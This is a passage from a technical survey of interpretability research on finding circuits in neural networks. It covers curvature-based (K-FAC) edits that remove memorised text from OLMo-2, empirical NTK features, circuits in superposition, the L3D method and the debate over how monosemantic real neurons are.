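The same paper turns the theory into a method. It approximates the Hessian by assuming, as the optimisation method K-FAC does, that activations and gradients vary independently and that different layers are uncoupled. For each layer, the Hessian then splits into a matrix of products of activations and a matrix of products of gradients. The interaction basis is a set of directions for the layer's activations in which the first matrix, and a version of the second taken one step further back, are both diagonal. The basis omits directions in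 which the activations never vary or that never affect the output.

This basis has the same directions, apart from their signs, after any invertible linear change of the layer's activations, including rescaling. The exception is repeated eigenvalues, for which the choice of directions is arbitrary, as it was in the copying network.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a variant that needs less computation because it uses each direction's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. They found the principal components of a layer's activations, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, dropped those with almost no variance, and rescaled the others to equal variance. They then rotated the result to the singular vectors of the matrix of effects on the next layer, and dropped directions with almost no effect. They built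 a graph with a node for each direction and edges representing the strength of influence between them, and divided it into modules with a standard clustering algorithm, using the logarithms of the strengths as edge weights, following the theory. They compared this method with using principal components alone.

One test used small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, trained from five random starts. Such models represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, which should hardly interact, so the test has a definite structure to look for. In the middle layer, across the five models, principal components included about 14 directions that did not affect the output, while the new basis included only 3. The new basis needed fewer edges than principal components through the attention layer in all five models, but through the MLP layer in only three. Its directions did not match single frequencies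 any better. In one model, chosen as the clearest example, the modules mostly matched the frequencies after some tuning of the algorithm. The match was poorer in the other models.

The results were better on a small image classifier for CIFAR-10. Interactions were sparser in every layer and for every random start. In the model the researchers examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In each layer, one direction accounted for nearly all of the model's ability to tell animals from vehicles. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the researchers had identified its role. However, the network was only somewhat better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels.

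On language models the method mostly failed. In GPT-2 small, an early model with 85 million parameters, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. Removing 80% to 95% of the interactions in a layer raised the loss by 0.1, but principal components did almost as well. In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, the new basis was consistently sparser than principal components through the attention and MLP layers. Neither model showed evidence of modules.

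They suspect that the method failed because it allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, whereas a layer with superposition would have more. Alternatively, the two independence assumptions may fail in language models, or the models may have no modules of this kind. The clustering step was also unreliable on modular addition, where there were separate frequencies to find, so its failure on GPT-2 is only weak evidence that the model lacks modules.

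## What curvature spectra separate in trained models

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted directions in a language model's weights by curvature, removed the flattest ones and measured which abilities the model lost. This is simpler than dividing a whole network into modules. The model largely stopped reciting memorised text and became much worse at arithmetic, while its logical reasoning hardly changed.

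### Curvature from two small matrices

They estimated the curvature with K-FAC, short for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed it to speed up training. Take one weight matrix W. For a given token, let a be the vector of activations that enters W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector Wa that comes out. A small change Δ to the matrix changes the loss on that token by gᵀΔa. The Fisher information averages the squares of these changes, using answers drawn from the model's own predictions. For a rank-one change Δ = uvᵀ, which reads direction v and writes direction u, the curvature is therefore the

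average of (g·u)² (a·v)².

K-FAC replaces this average of a product by a product of averages:

average of (g·u)² × average of (a·v)².

Both averages come from small matrices, A (the average of aaᵀ) and G (the average of ggᵀ). If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the estimated curvature along uvᵀ is λμ. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the exact Fisher information has 10¹² entries, while A and G have a million each.

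Within a layer, K-FAC treats products of activations as independent of products of gradients. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) points out that this is a weaker assumption than independence of the activations and gradients themselves. Martens and Grosse still call it "a major approximation", though it captured the coarse structure of the Fisher information in a small network. The tokens of a text influence one another, so language models need a further simplification. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes fitting the two matrices as if the tokens were independent.

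Researchers who use K-FAC to find eigenvectors usually ignore all coupling between layers. The original K-FAC experiments give little support for this, because Martens and Grosse found that the inverse of the Fisher information was roughly block-diagonal, with one block per layer, but the Fisher information itself was not.

Both assumptions discard information about circuits. Suppose two circuits pass through the same matrix. On half the inputs the first reads v₁ and writes u₁, and on the other half the second reads v₂ and writes u₂, each with strength 1. The exact curvature is ½ along u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, and 0 along the mixed directions u₁v₂ᵀ and u₂v₁ᵀ, which no input uses. K-FAC gives ¼ for all four, so it recovers the directions the matrix reads and writes but not how they are paired. Ignoring the coupling between layers also hides how a circuit continues from one layer to the next.

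Merullo and colleagues applied K-FAC to the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights and public training data. They computed A and G from about 20 million tokens of training text, and wrote each matrix as a sum with one rank-one piece for every pair of eigenvectors:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.

They ranked the pieces by λ_i μ_j, kept the highest-ranked ones until their products summed to a chosen share of the total, and deleted the rest.

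This ranking ignores C_ij, which is how much of each piece the matrix contains. If the estimate is accurate, deleting a piece raises the loss by about ½ λ_i μ_j C_ij², so a large piece in a flat direction can matter more than a small piece in a sharp one. The baseline, singular value truncation, instead ranks the singular pieces of W by size and ignores how sensitive the loss is to each.

### Sharp one at a time, flat on average

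Earlier researchers had linked memorisation to high curvature, because a small change to the weights easily spoils a model's memory of a particular example. Merullo and colleagues looked for memorisation in low-curvature directions. The two views are compatible, because the earlier work measured the loss on one example at a time, while Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, which averages over many.

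Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* by writing the Fisher information as an average of one matrix per example. Suppose a model has memorised one text out of a million, and the direction that stores it has a curvature of 1,000 on that text and 0 on all others. Its average curvature is then 0.001, while a mechanism that every text uses, with a curvature of only 1 on each, has an average of 1. No example contributes negative curvature, so nothing cancels, but averaging makes a direction that serves only one example very flat.

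Before removing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised passages rely more on flat directions. They compared how strongly the activations entering the layer 22 MLP point along different eigenvectors of A for memorised and ordinary text. Activations were 23.1% stronger for memorised text along the flattest half of the eigenvectors, and 26% stronger for ordinary text along the sharpest tenth. In the bands between, the difference shifted consistently toward ordinary text as the directions got sharper. The singular vectors of the weights also separated the two kinds of text in a few places, but without this consistent order.

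### How much recitation the edit removes

The main edit changed two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature. To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could supply the last eight tokens of well-known historical quotations.

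They compared the edit with singular value truncation and with BalancedSubnet. BalancedSubnet trains a mask over individual MLP weights to raise the loss on a list of memorised passages while keeping it low on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about ordinary text. At a perplexity of 19, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 19 tokens.

| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Exact recitation, training text | Exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity |
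|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Supervised mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

All three edits nearly eliminated recitation of the training text. The mask did much worse on the quotations, none of which were on its list, perhaps because it had learned to suppress particular passages. The comparison therefore does not show that memories are localised in directions rather than in individual weights. The mask also damaged the model's output in a way that the recitation scores do not measure. On many prompts the masked model started repeating the word "measure", for example after correctly giving "down" as the opposite of "up".

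K-FAC can compute the curvature without a list of memorised passages, but Merullo and colleagues used such passages to choose the layers and the cutoff. The edit also left some traces of the memories. When they perturbed the positions of the prompts, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens exactly, up from 6.6.

Singular value truncation did about as well in this model, so the success of the K-FAC edit is not strong evidence for the curvature basis. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which recited 27.7% of quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after truncation. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the directions with large singular values in a matrix may happen to line up with its sharp directions, but they did not test this directly.

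The best truncation was in layer 21, which the K-FAC edit did not change. As with the edits that stopped Qwen's loops, changes in different places had nearly the same effect, so neither edit shows where the recited text is stored.

The curvature basis did better in image classifiers. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the training images. A model can learn these labels only by memorising them. The researchers then edited the models' first and last MLP layers.

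| Edit to the vision transformer | Random labels reproduced | True labels recovered | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Singular value truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After the K-FAC edit, the model gave the true label for two-thirds of the images whose random labels it had memorised. It must therefore have kept a general ability to classify these images, even while memorisation overrode it. In this case, the two were separable enough that removing the memorisation improved classification.

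Training with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, typically made memorised and ordinary images differ more sharply across the spectrum. The penalty also adds curvature unrelated to the task. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) shows this in a model that multiplies two weights, like the example in the previous section. With a target of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the direction that leaves the product unchanged has a curvature of 0.2 in the penalised loss but zero in the Fisher information. Sorting directions by the Hessian of the penalised loss could therefore rank some that have no effect on the output above rarely used ones that matter.

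### From recitation to reasoning

Most of what language models do falls between pure recitation and pure reasoning, so Merullo and colleagues compared the edited OLMo-2 7B's accuracy with the original's on a wide range of tests. On the tests they highlight, the edited model's accuracy was 95–106% of the original's in logical reasoning, 93–99% in answering questions from a supplied text, 74–86% in recalling facts without one, and 66–74% in mathematics. For recitation, the figure was 3–16%.

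| Test | Original | After K-FAC edit | After supervised mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Trivia questions, with source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Trivia questions, without source text | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of examination questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. The model kept only 40% of its accuracy on multistep arithmetic, so the highlighted range for mathematics understates the damage to pure calculation.

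Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised the sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Either would produce flat directions, because few inputs would rely on what was memorised or on those mechanisms. Their results on facts also fit this link between rare use and flatness. The edit hardly changed recall of the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% relative to the original.

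The supervised mask removed nearly all recitation of the listed passages and lowered the model's multistep arithmetic performance by only two percentage points, so for those passages recitation and arithmetic were largely separable. The K-FAC edit damaged both because both depend on directions of low curvature. That does not show that they share weights, since two directions can be equally flat but otherwise unrelated.

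In *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from their interpretability company, Goodfire, the researchers conclude more broadly that many memorised examples seem to share a region of the curvature spectrum. The same distinction applies here, because that region is a range of eigenvalues rather than a place in parameter space. If each memory has its own direction, as their explanation of the flatness suggests, the memories can be spread over thousands of perpendicular directions and still fall in the same range.

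The experiment therefore separates broad kinds of behaviour along a continuum, from widely shared mechanisms to narrow ones. It does not divide the flat directions into circuits for particular facts or sums. The eigenvectors alone are unlikely to do this, because small eigenvalues are usually too close together to meet the eigenvalue-gap condition. Each rank-one piece is also a product of vectors from two sets, and the vectors within each set must be perpendicular to one another. Methods that learn rank-one pieces by training don't have this constraint.

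### The same test with exact curvature

The results could in principle depend on K-FAC's assumption about activations and gradients. Bernstein and colleagues avoided it by computing the exact Fisher information of each layer in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, though they still ignored the coupling between layers. They made the network memorise either 500 images of random noise with random labels, or ordinary photographs with 10% of them mislabelled. Then they kept only the part of a layer's weights that lay along the top eigenvectors.

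With about 45 eigenvectors in the first layer, the network reached nearly full accuracy on ordinary photographs but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had learned for them. In the last layer, accuracy on the two kinds of image rose together, and no cutoff separated them. So the separation does not depend on K-FAC, but it exists only in some layers.

A direction's place in the spectrum also depends on which examples go into the average. For the network trained with wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher information once from correctly labelled images only and once from a sample that included mislabelled ones. In a late layer, the first version separated memorised labels from general knowledge much better than the second. When they combined all the layers, only the first version separated them at all. By the same reasoning, a sample with more arithmetic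 should make a language model's arithmetic directions sharper, and the edit would then spare more of them.

They also measured how much each example contributes to each eigenvector. In the first layer, ordinary photographs dominated the sharp directions and noise images dominated the flat ones. However, the ratio between the contributions of mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs was constant across the whole spectrum. This may be because a mislabelled photograph still looks like a photograph and uses the network's general features.

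Bernstein and colleagues came closer to locating a single memory by computing the Fisher information from one example and removing its top eigenvectors from the weights. After they did this for a mislabelled photograph, the network gave the photograph's true label more often than the memorised one. Removing nine eigenvectors left accuracy on the mislabelled photographs as a group at 99.8% and lowered accuracy on new images from 73.4% to 72.4%. Damage to the chosen example was expected, because its output is most sensitive to these directions, but the survival of the other memories suggests that each has directions largely to itself. This was not true of the noise images, where removing nine eigenvectors for one image cut accuracy on the whole set from 100% to 75.6%.

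A simple linear model shows why removing flat directions can also destroy useful knowledge. It has r informative features and d irrelevant ones, which Bernstein and colleagues call a barcode because they let the model recognise individual training examples. Each barcode feature has a variance of 1. With n training examples and noisy labels, the model uses the barcode to fit the noise, and deleting the barcode weights lowers the expected squared error on new data by

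(variance of the label noise) × d/(n − r − d − 1).

With 100 barcode features and n − r = 400, the reduction is about a third of the noise variance. But this assumes that we can distinguish informative features from barcode features. An informative feature stands out in the spectrum only if its variance is greater than 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.5 in this example. The eigenvectors of weaker features mix with the barcode, so an edit that removes the flat directions removes those features too. Such edits may damage a language model's arithmetic and recall of rare facts for a similar reason, although we can't establish this from the linear model.

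### Features from the empirical neural tangent kernel

Curvature sorts directions in parameter space, but the same derivatives can also sort inputs. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, uses them to look for features. For a network with one output f, let J be the matrix with a row for each input and a column for each weight, whose entries are the derivatives of f. Multiplying Jᵀ by J sums over the inputs and gives the curvature matrix for squared error, up to a constant. Multiplying J by Jᵀ sums over the weights instead, and gives the empirical neural tangent kernel:

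K(x, x′) = Σ over weights w of (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w).

The kernel is large for two inputs if a weight change that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. Each eigenvector of the kernel assigns a number to every input, so it can be compared with a feature that is present in some inputs and absent in others. For networks with many outputs, Lin analyses one output at a time or stacks them into one larger matrix.

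For example, let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and take the three inputs (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The kernel has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its top eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, 0), which is nonzero only on the two inputs that use w₁. The next eigenvector is (0, 0, 1), which is nonzero only on the input that uses w₂.

Lin first tested the method on addition modulo 29, where earlier work had established how the trained networks compute the answer. One network, an MLP with a single hidden layer, represents the numbers a and b as waves of 14 frequencies and combines them into waves in a + b and a − b. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 eigenvectors and again after the next 56. Each block of 56 is the right size for two families of waves, since each family has 28 dimensions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency). The first block matched the waves in a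 and b, with an overlap of 27.5 out of 28 for the waves in a. The second matched the waves in a + b and a − b, with an overlap of 26.5 for a + b. Random vectors had an overlap of about 1.8.

Only the second block is evidence of learning. The first block existed before training, because the kernel reflects the form of the inputs and the architecture. The second block's match with the waves in a + b grew during training, fastest around the start of grokking, when a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to solve new ones.

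The other network was a one-layer transformer, which used only a few frequencies. These depend on its random starting weights, so the inputs and architecture alone could not have determined them. In the run that Lin describes in detail, the network used two. Lin took derivatives for only one weight matrix at a time and found that the top five eigenvectors matched waves of these two frequencies almost perfectly, with overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4.

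However, this does not always require looking at the weights. In Lin's formulas for the transformer's last matrix, which turns activations into scores for the possible answers, the kernel for each answer depends only on how similar the activations entering the matrix are. Its eigenvectors are therefore what principal component analysis of those activations would find without first subtracting their mean.

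In a language model, the kernel for an earlier layer also depends on how later layers use that layer's output. Lin tested whether this helps in Gemma-3-270M, using 1,024 short passages from children's stories and 14 grammatical features of the next word, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb. For each feature, Lin chose the best of the top 25 eigenvectors from each of the 18 layers on half the passages and tested it on the other half. The score is the chance that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

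| Feature of the next word | Kernel eigenvector | Principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features, though typically by only about 0.03. The test may favour the kernel somewhat, because the features describe the word the model is about to predict and the kernel consists of derivatives of the model's predictions. Lin also points out that the results are correlational, since no experiment changed the model along these eigenvectors to see whether its behaviour changed.

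Even a perfect match would find a feature rather than a circuit. An eigenvector of the kernel shows which inputs the network treats alike, but not which weights make it do so. There is a standard way to get from one to the other. If ψ is an eigenvector of the kernel with a nonzero eigenvalue, then

Jᵀψ = Σ over inputs x of ψ(x) × (the gradient of f at x)

is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue, and therefore a direction in parameter space. In the three-input example, Jᵀ turns (1, 1, 0) into (2, 0), which points along w₁ alone.

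A further experiment would be needed to test whether a grammatical feature is localised in such a direction. It would involve computing the direction for, say, plural nouns, removing the part of the weights along it, and checking that the model loses its ability to handle plurals and little else. Like any eigenvector of the curvature, the direction could still mix several circuits.

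## Circuits that share the same weights

An eigenvector of the curvature can mix several circuits because the circuits may overlap in the weights. Assumption 2 requires each computation to have its own weights or directions, which is impossible if a network has more computations than it has room to separate. Such a network can still work if only a few of the computations are active on any one input.

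### Features that share dimensions

Superposition is easiest to see in activations. Suppose a network has to pass five features through two hidden units and then recover them. It can give the features five directions in the plane of the two units, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. If only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, projecting the hidden activations onto its direction gives 1. Projecting them onto the two neighbouring directions gives 0.31, and onto the two far ones gives −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from all five values and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and sets the other four to zero.

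This fails when several features are active at the same time. When only features 1 and 3 are active, the reading is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them, so the strongest reading is for a feature that is absent. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that rarely occur together.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. In the rotated copying network from the first section, both hidden units respond to both inputs, but there are only two features for two units, and rotating the layer back gives each feature its own unit. If the two units represented five features, no rotation could do this, because five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

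Eigenvectors can sometimes sort overlapping features into groups. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors point to the corners of a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. If the columns of W are the five directions, the matrix WWᵀ has the eigenvalue 1.5 twice, for the plane, and the eigenvalue 2 once, for the axis. Its eigenvectors separate rock, paper and scissors from heads and tails, but they can't separate rock from paper, because any two perpendicular vectors in the plane can serve as eigenvectors. The grouping also requires different eigenvalues. If the plane held four features arranged in a square, its eigenvalue would also be 2, and the eigenvectors would no longer separate the plane from the axis.

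### From features to circuits

Features can be in superposition even when circuits are not. In the five-feature network, each feature has two weights leading into the hidden units and two leading out, and no other feature uses them. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) say that circuits are in superposition when they share weights or, more generally, when their directions in parameter space are not perpendicular. They think real networks are highly unlikely to avoid this, because perpendicular directions would limit how many circuits the weights can hold. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also treats superposition as an obstacle to reading a model's weights directly.

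Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 paper on language model parameters cites a construction in which 64 rank-one circuits run in layers only 21 neurons wide. A simpler network with 16 neurons per layer shows how so many circuits can fit.

Suppose a town has eight streets and eight avenues, and each circuit represents one crossing. Each layer has 16 neurons, one for each street and one for each avenue. The circuit for Street 3 and Avenue 5 is active when those two neurons are at 1 and the other 14 are at 0. The circuit only has to pass this pattern on to the next layer. If c is the column vector of the 16 activations for the crossing, the matrix ½ccᵀ does this, because it maps c to itself.

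If we add up the 64 matrices and feed in one crossing, the two correct neurons receive 4.5 and the other 14 receive 0.5. Subtracting 0.5, applying a ReLU and dividing by 4 restores the original pattern exactly, so all 64 circuits work as long as only one is active at a time. If the crossings of Street 3 with Avenue 5 and Street 6 with Avenue 2 are both active, the same four neurons are on as for Street 3 with Avenue 2 and Street 6 with Avenue 5, so the next layer cannot distinguish the two pairs.

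Eight of the circuits write to the neuron for Street 3, one for each avenue. Their contributions add up to a weight of 4 from the Street 3 neuron in the layer before and a weight of ½ from each avenue neuron. These weights fill one row of the matrix, and the row alone doesn't show which part of it belongs to which circuit. A matrix with a single nonzero row has rank one. The same happens at every other neuron, so the layer can be written as a sum of 16 rank-one matrices, one per neuron, as well as a sum of 64, one per circuit.

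No partition of the weights can separate these circuits, because eight of them use the largest weight into the Street 3 neuron. There are also too few singular vectors to separate them, since a 16 × 16 matrix has at most 16 pairs and a matrix of width 21 has at most 21. The parameter space of a 16 × 16 matrix has 256 perpendicular directions, one for each weight, but the circuits' directions aren't perpendicular. Two circuits that share a street have an overlap of 0.25, where identical directions have an overlap of 1, so a set of perpendicular eigenvectors cannot include both.

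One can instead look for directions that can overlap. A set with more directions than the space has dimensions is called overcomplete. A vector can be written as a sum of such directions in many ways, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is that each input should need only a few directions.

The number of circuits in the town network depends on the rule used to define a circuit, as it does in the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched. Subtracting the matrix of one crossing lowers that crossing's signal only from 4.5 to 3.5, because the other circuits on the same street and avenue keep passing it on. Under a strict removal test, the town network might be better described as having 16 circuits, one for each street and avenue.

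### How many circuits fit

In the town network, the unwanted signals are all equal, so a fixed threshold removes them. Circuits that do different things produce irregular noise, which limits how many can share a layer. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, estimated this limit for many small networks packed into a large one. If each small network has d neurons per layer and the large network has D, the number T of small networks can grow until roughly

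T d² = D².

Each side counts the weights in a layer, so what runs out is weights rather than neurons.

The noise is easy to calculate for the simplest case, d = 1. Let circuit i read a random direction vᵢ and write a random direction uᵢ, both of length 1, so that W is the sum of all the matrices uᵢvᵢᵀ. If only circuit 1 is active, the layer's output is

W v₁ = u₁ + Σ (vᵢ·v₁) uᵢ, summed over the other circuits.

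The first term is the signal and the sum is noise. Two random directions in D dimensions overlap by about 1/√D. When the next layer reads along one direction, a typical noise term therefore adds about 1/D, with a random sign, and T such terms add up to about √T/D. If z circuits are active at once, the noise is about √(zT)/D. In a layer of width 1,000 with 10,000 circuits, the noise is about 0.1 for one active circuit and 0.3 for ten, compared with a signal of 1.

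Using several layers makes this harder, because each layer also passes on noise from the previous one. Without a nonlinearity to suppress it, the noise in this example would grow by a factor of about √(T/D), or 3.2, per layer, and would be as large as the signal after three layers. The errors in the first construction grow too large over several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) corrected this in *Circuits in Superposition 2* by changing the construction to keep the errors under control. The number of circuits that fit is still roughly proportional to the number of weights.

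These results show what weights can hold, but training may not find such arrangements. They also clarify why spectral methods would have trouble if it did. The 10,000 circuits in the example far outnumber the matrix's 1,000 pairs of singular vectors. A full Hessian would have enough eigenvectors, one for each of the million weights, but the overlap between circuits would still be a problem.

### Finding overlapping directions from gradients

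Chrisman and colleagues developed Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) to find circuits that overlap. It starts from gradients for single inputs, because averaging over inputs can hide the circuits' directions in parameter space. Suppose three circuits share two weights, their directions lie 60 degrees apart, and each input uses one circuit. If the three are used equally often, the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g is a multiple of the identity matrix. Every direction is then an eigenvector, so the eigenvectors don't identify the circuits. But each gradient still lies along one of three lines, which a method can find by representing every gradient with as few directions as possible.

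For each input x, L3D picks another input at random and uses the network's output on it as a reference, y. It then computes

g = the gradient of div(f(x, w), y) with respect to the weights w,

where f(x, w) is the network's output and div measures how far apart two outputs are. Chrisman and colleagues used squared error for their toy models and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for real ones. The gradient shows which changes to the weights would move the output on x towards or away from y. Comparing the output with itself would not work, because that distance is already at its minimum and has a gradient of zero.

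L3D learns two matrices. V_in turns a gradient into a short list of numbers, one for each candidate direction, and V_out turns such a list back into a gradient. In between, L3D keeps the largest tenth of the numbers across a batch of inputs and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the error

‖g − V_out Λ V_in g‖ / ‖g‖,

where Λ stands for this selection. The columns of V_out are the candidate circuits. L3D restricts them to low rank, partly to save computation and partly because a circuit that handles few features should need only a few dimensions.

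Chrisman and colleagues tested the method on four toy networks, each trained on inputs with few active features.

| Network's task | Hidden layers | What L3D found |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce 5 features | one, 2 units | 5 directions, one per feature |
| Compute 10 weighted sums of 10 features | one, 5 units | 10 directions, one per feature |
| Compute weighted sums of 30 features that switch on in groups of five | one | 6 directions, one per group, and 2 unused |
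| Square each of 5 numbers | four, 10 units each | 5 directions, one per number |

The first network has superposed features but no superposed circuits, so only the second begins to test L3D on circuits that share weights. In the second network, each weight from a hidden unit to an output serves several features. L3D still separated the features, and the weights in its directions closely matched the true coefficients of the sums (r² = 0.92). In the third network, each circuit handles five features and so should have rank five, but rank-one directions described the gradients nearly as well. The rank that works best in L3D is therefore not a reliable measure of a circuit's complexity.

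The reconstruction error was 19% in the first network, 6.4% in the second and 32% in the fourth. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% to interference when several features are active at once. They expect less interference in larger networks, which have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. Much of the 32% error probably comes from a setting they left unchanged, which keeps only the largest tenth of the numbers. With only five directions, that leaves an average of half a direction per input.

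They then moved the weights along one direction at a time. In the first network, this mainly changed the outputs for inputs that contained the matching feature. It had a small effect on inputs with overlapping features, and a large enough step switched the computation off completely. In the squaring network, each direction also mainly affected the matching number. Very large steps changed the other outputs too, but much less than the intended one. When the researchers moved the weights along several directions at once, each output responded mostly to its own direction. This is good evidence for weak coupling (assumption 3) in a network where the circuits probably share weights.

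The evidence from real models is more limited. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention block of an eight-million-parameter language model, trained on children's stories, into 100 directions, with a reconstruction error of 40%. They could interpret most of the directions from the texts on which each had the strongest effect. One affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank", another the prediction of "a" after "Once upon", and a third the choice of a second name after phrases like "Lily and". In one block of MobileNetV3-Small, an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23%, but many directions were harder to interpret and 40% were never used. For both models, the interpretations rest on derivatives at the trained weights, which is weaker evidence than the steps through parameter space in the toy networks.

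L3D's main limitation is its reliance on these derivatives, since a gradient describes a network only for small changes. If a ReLU neuron is off for some input, its weights have a gradient of zero there, even if a modest change would switch it on. A gradient would also have missed much of the effect of Syed's edit to Qwen, because the edit's two parts had a large effect together but little separately. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that local methods work as well as they do because large models have more parameters than they need, so the loss changes gently around the trained weights. A training method that packed circuits more tightly could remove this advantage. L3D's directions also have no fixed sign or size, so they do not add up to the network's weights, unlike the parts in adversarial Parameter Decomposition, which must.

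### How much real neurons mix

This would matter less if real networks made little use of superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped put that evidence forward. He did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. From it, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

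Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixing by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that researchers had long cited as an arbitrary mixture because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He also reports that changing the model's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none.

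The 90% figure depends on what one counts, as Cammarata says. Including weaker activations tends to add related meanings to a neuron, and someone has to decide which meanings are close enough to treat as one. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but that was an older model, studied with older tools. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, reporting that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

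Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures to him. The objection has some force, because a description that is abstract enough can cover almost any pair of things. It applies less to the V-shape explanation, which predicts new cases such as the flames. A stricter test would check whether the rest of the network treats the different cases alike.

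*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the essay, came closer to such a test. The researchers traced what drives each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and how later parts of the model use that neuron's output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others, though some were mixed. Using descriptions of the neurons written by AI agents, another model could distinguish texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers to zero on every token raised the loss by only 2.9%.

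In that last result, the neurons that matter at a time are few only as a proportion of the total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If two unrelated tokens drew their neurons independently in the largest model, they would still share about 61,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also needs more neurons than their figure suggests, because they left untouched the expert that processes every token. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule.

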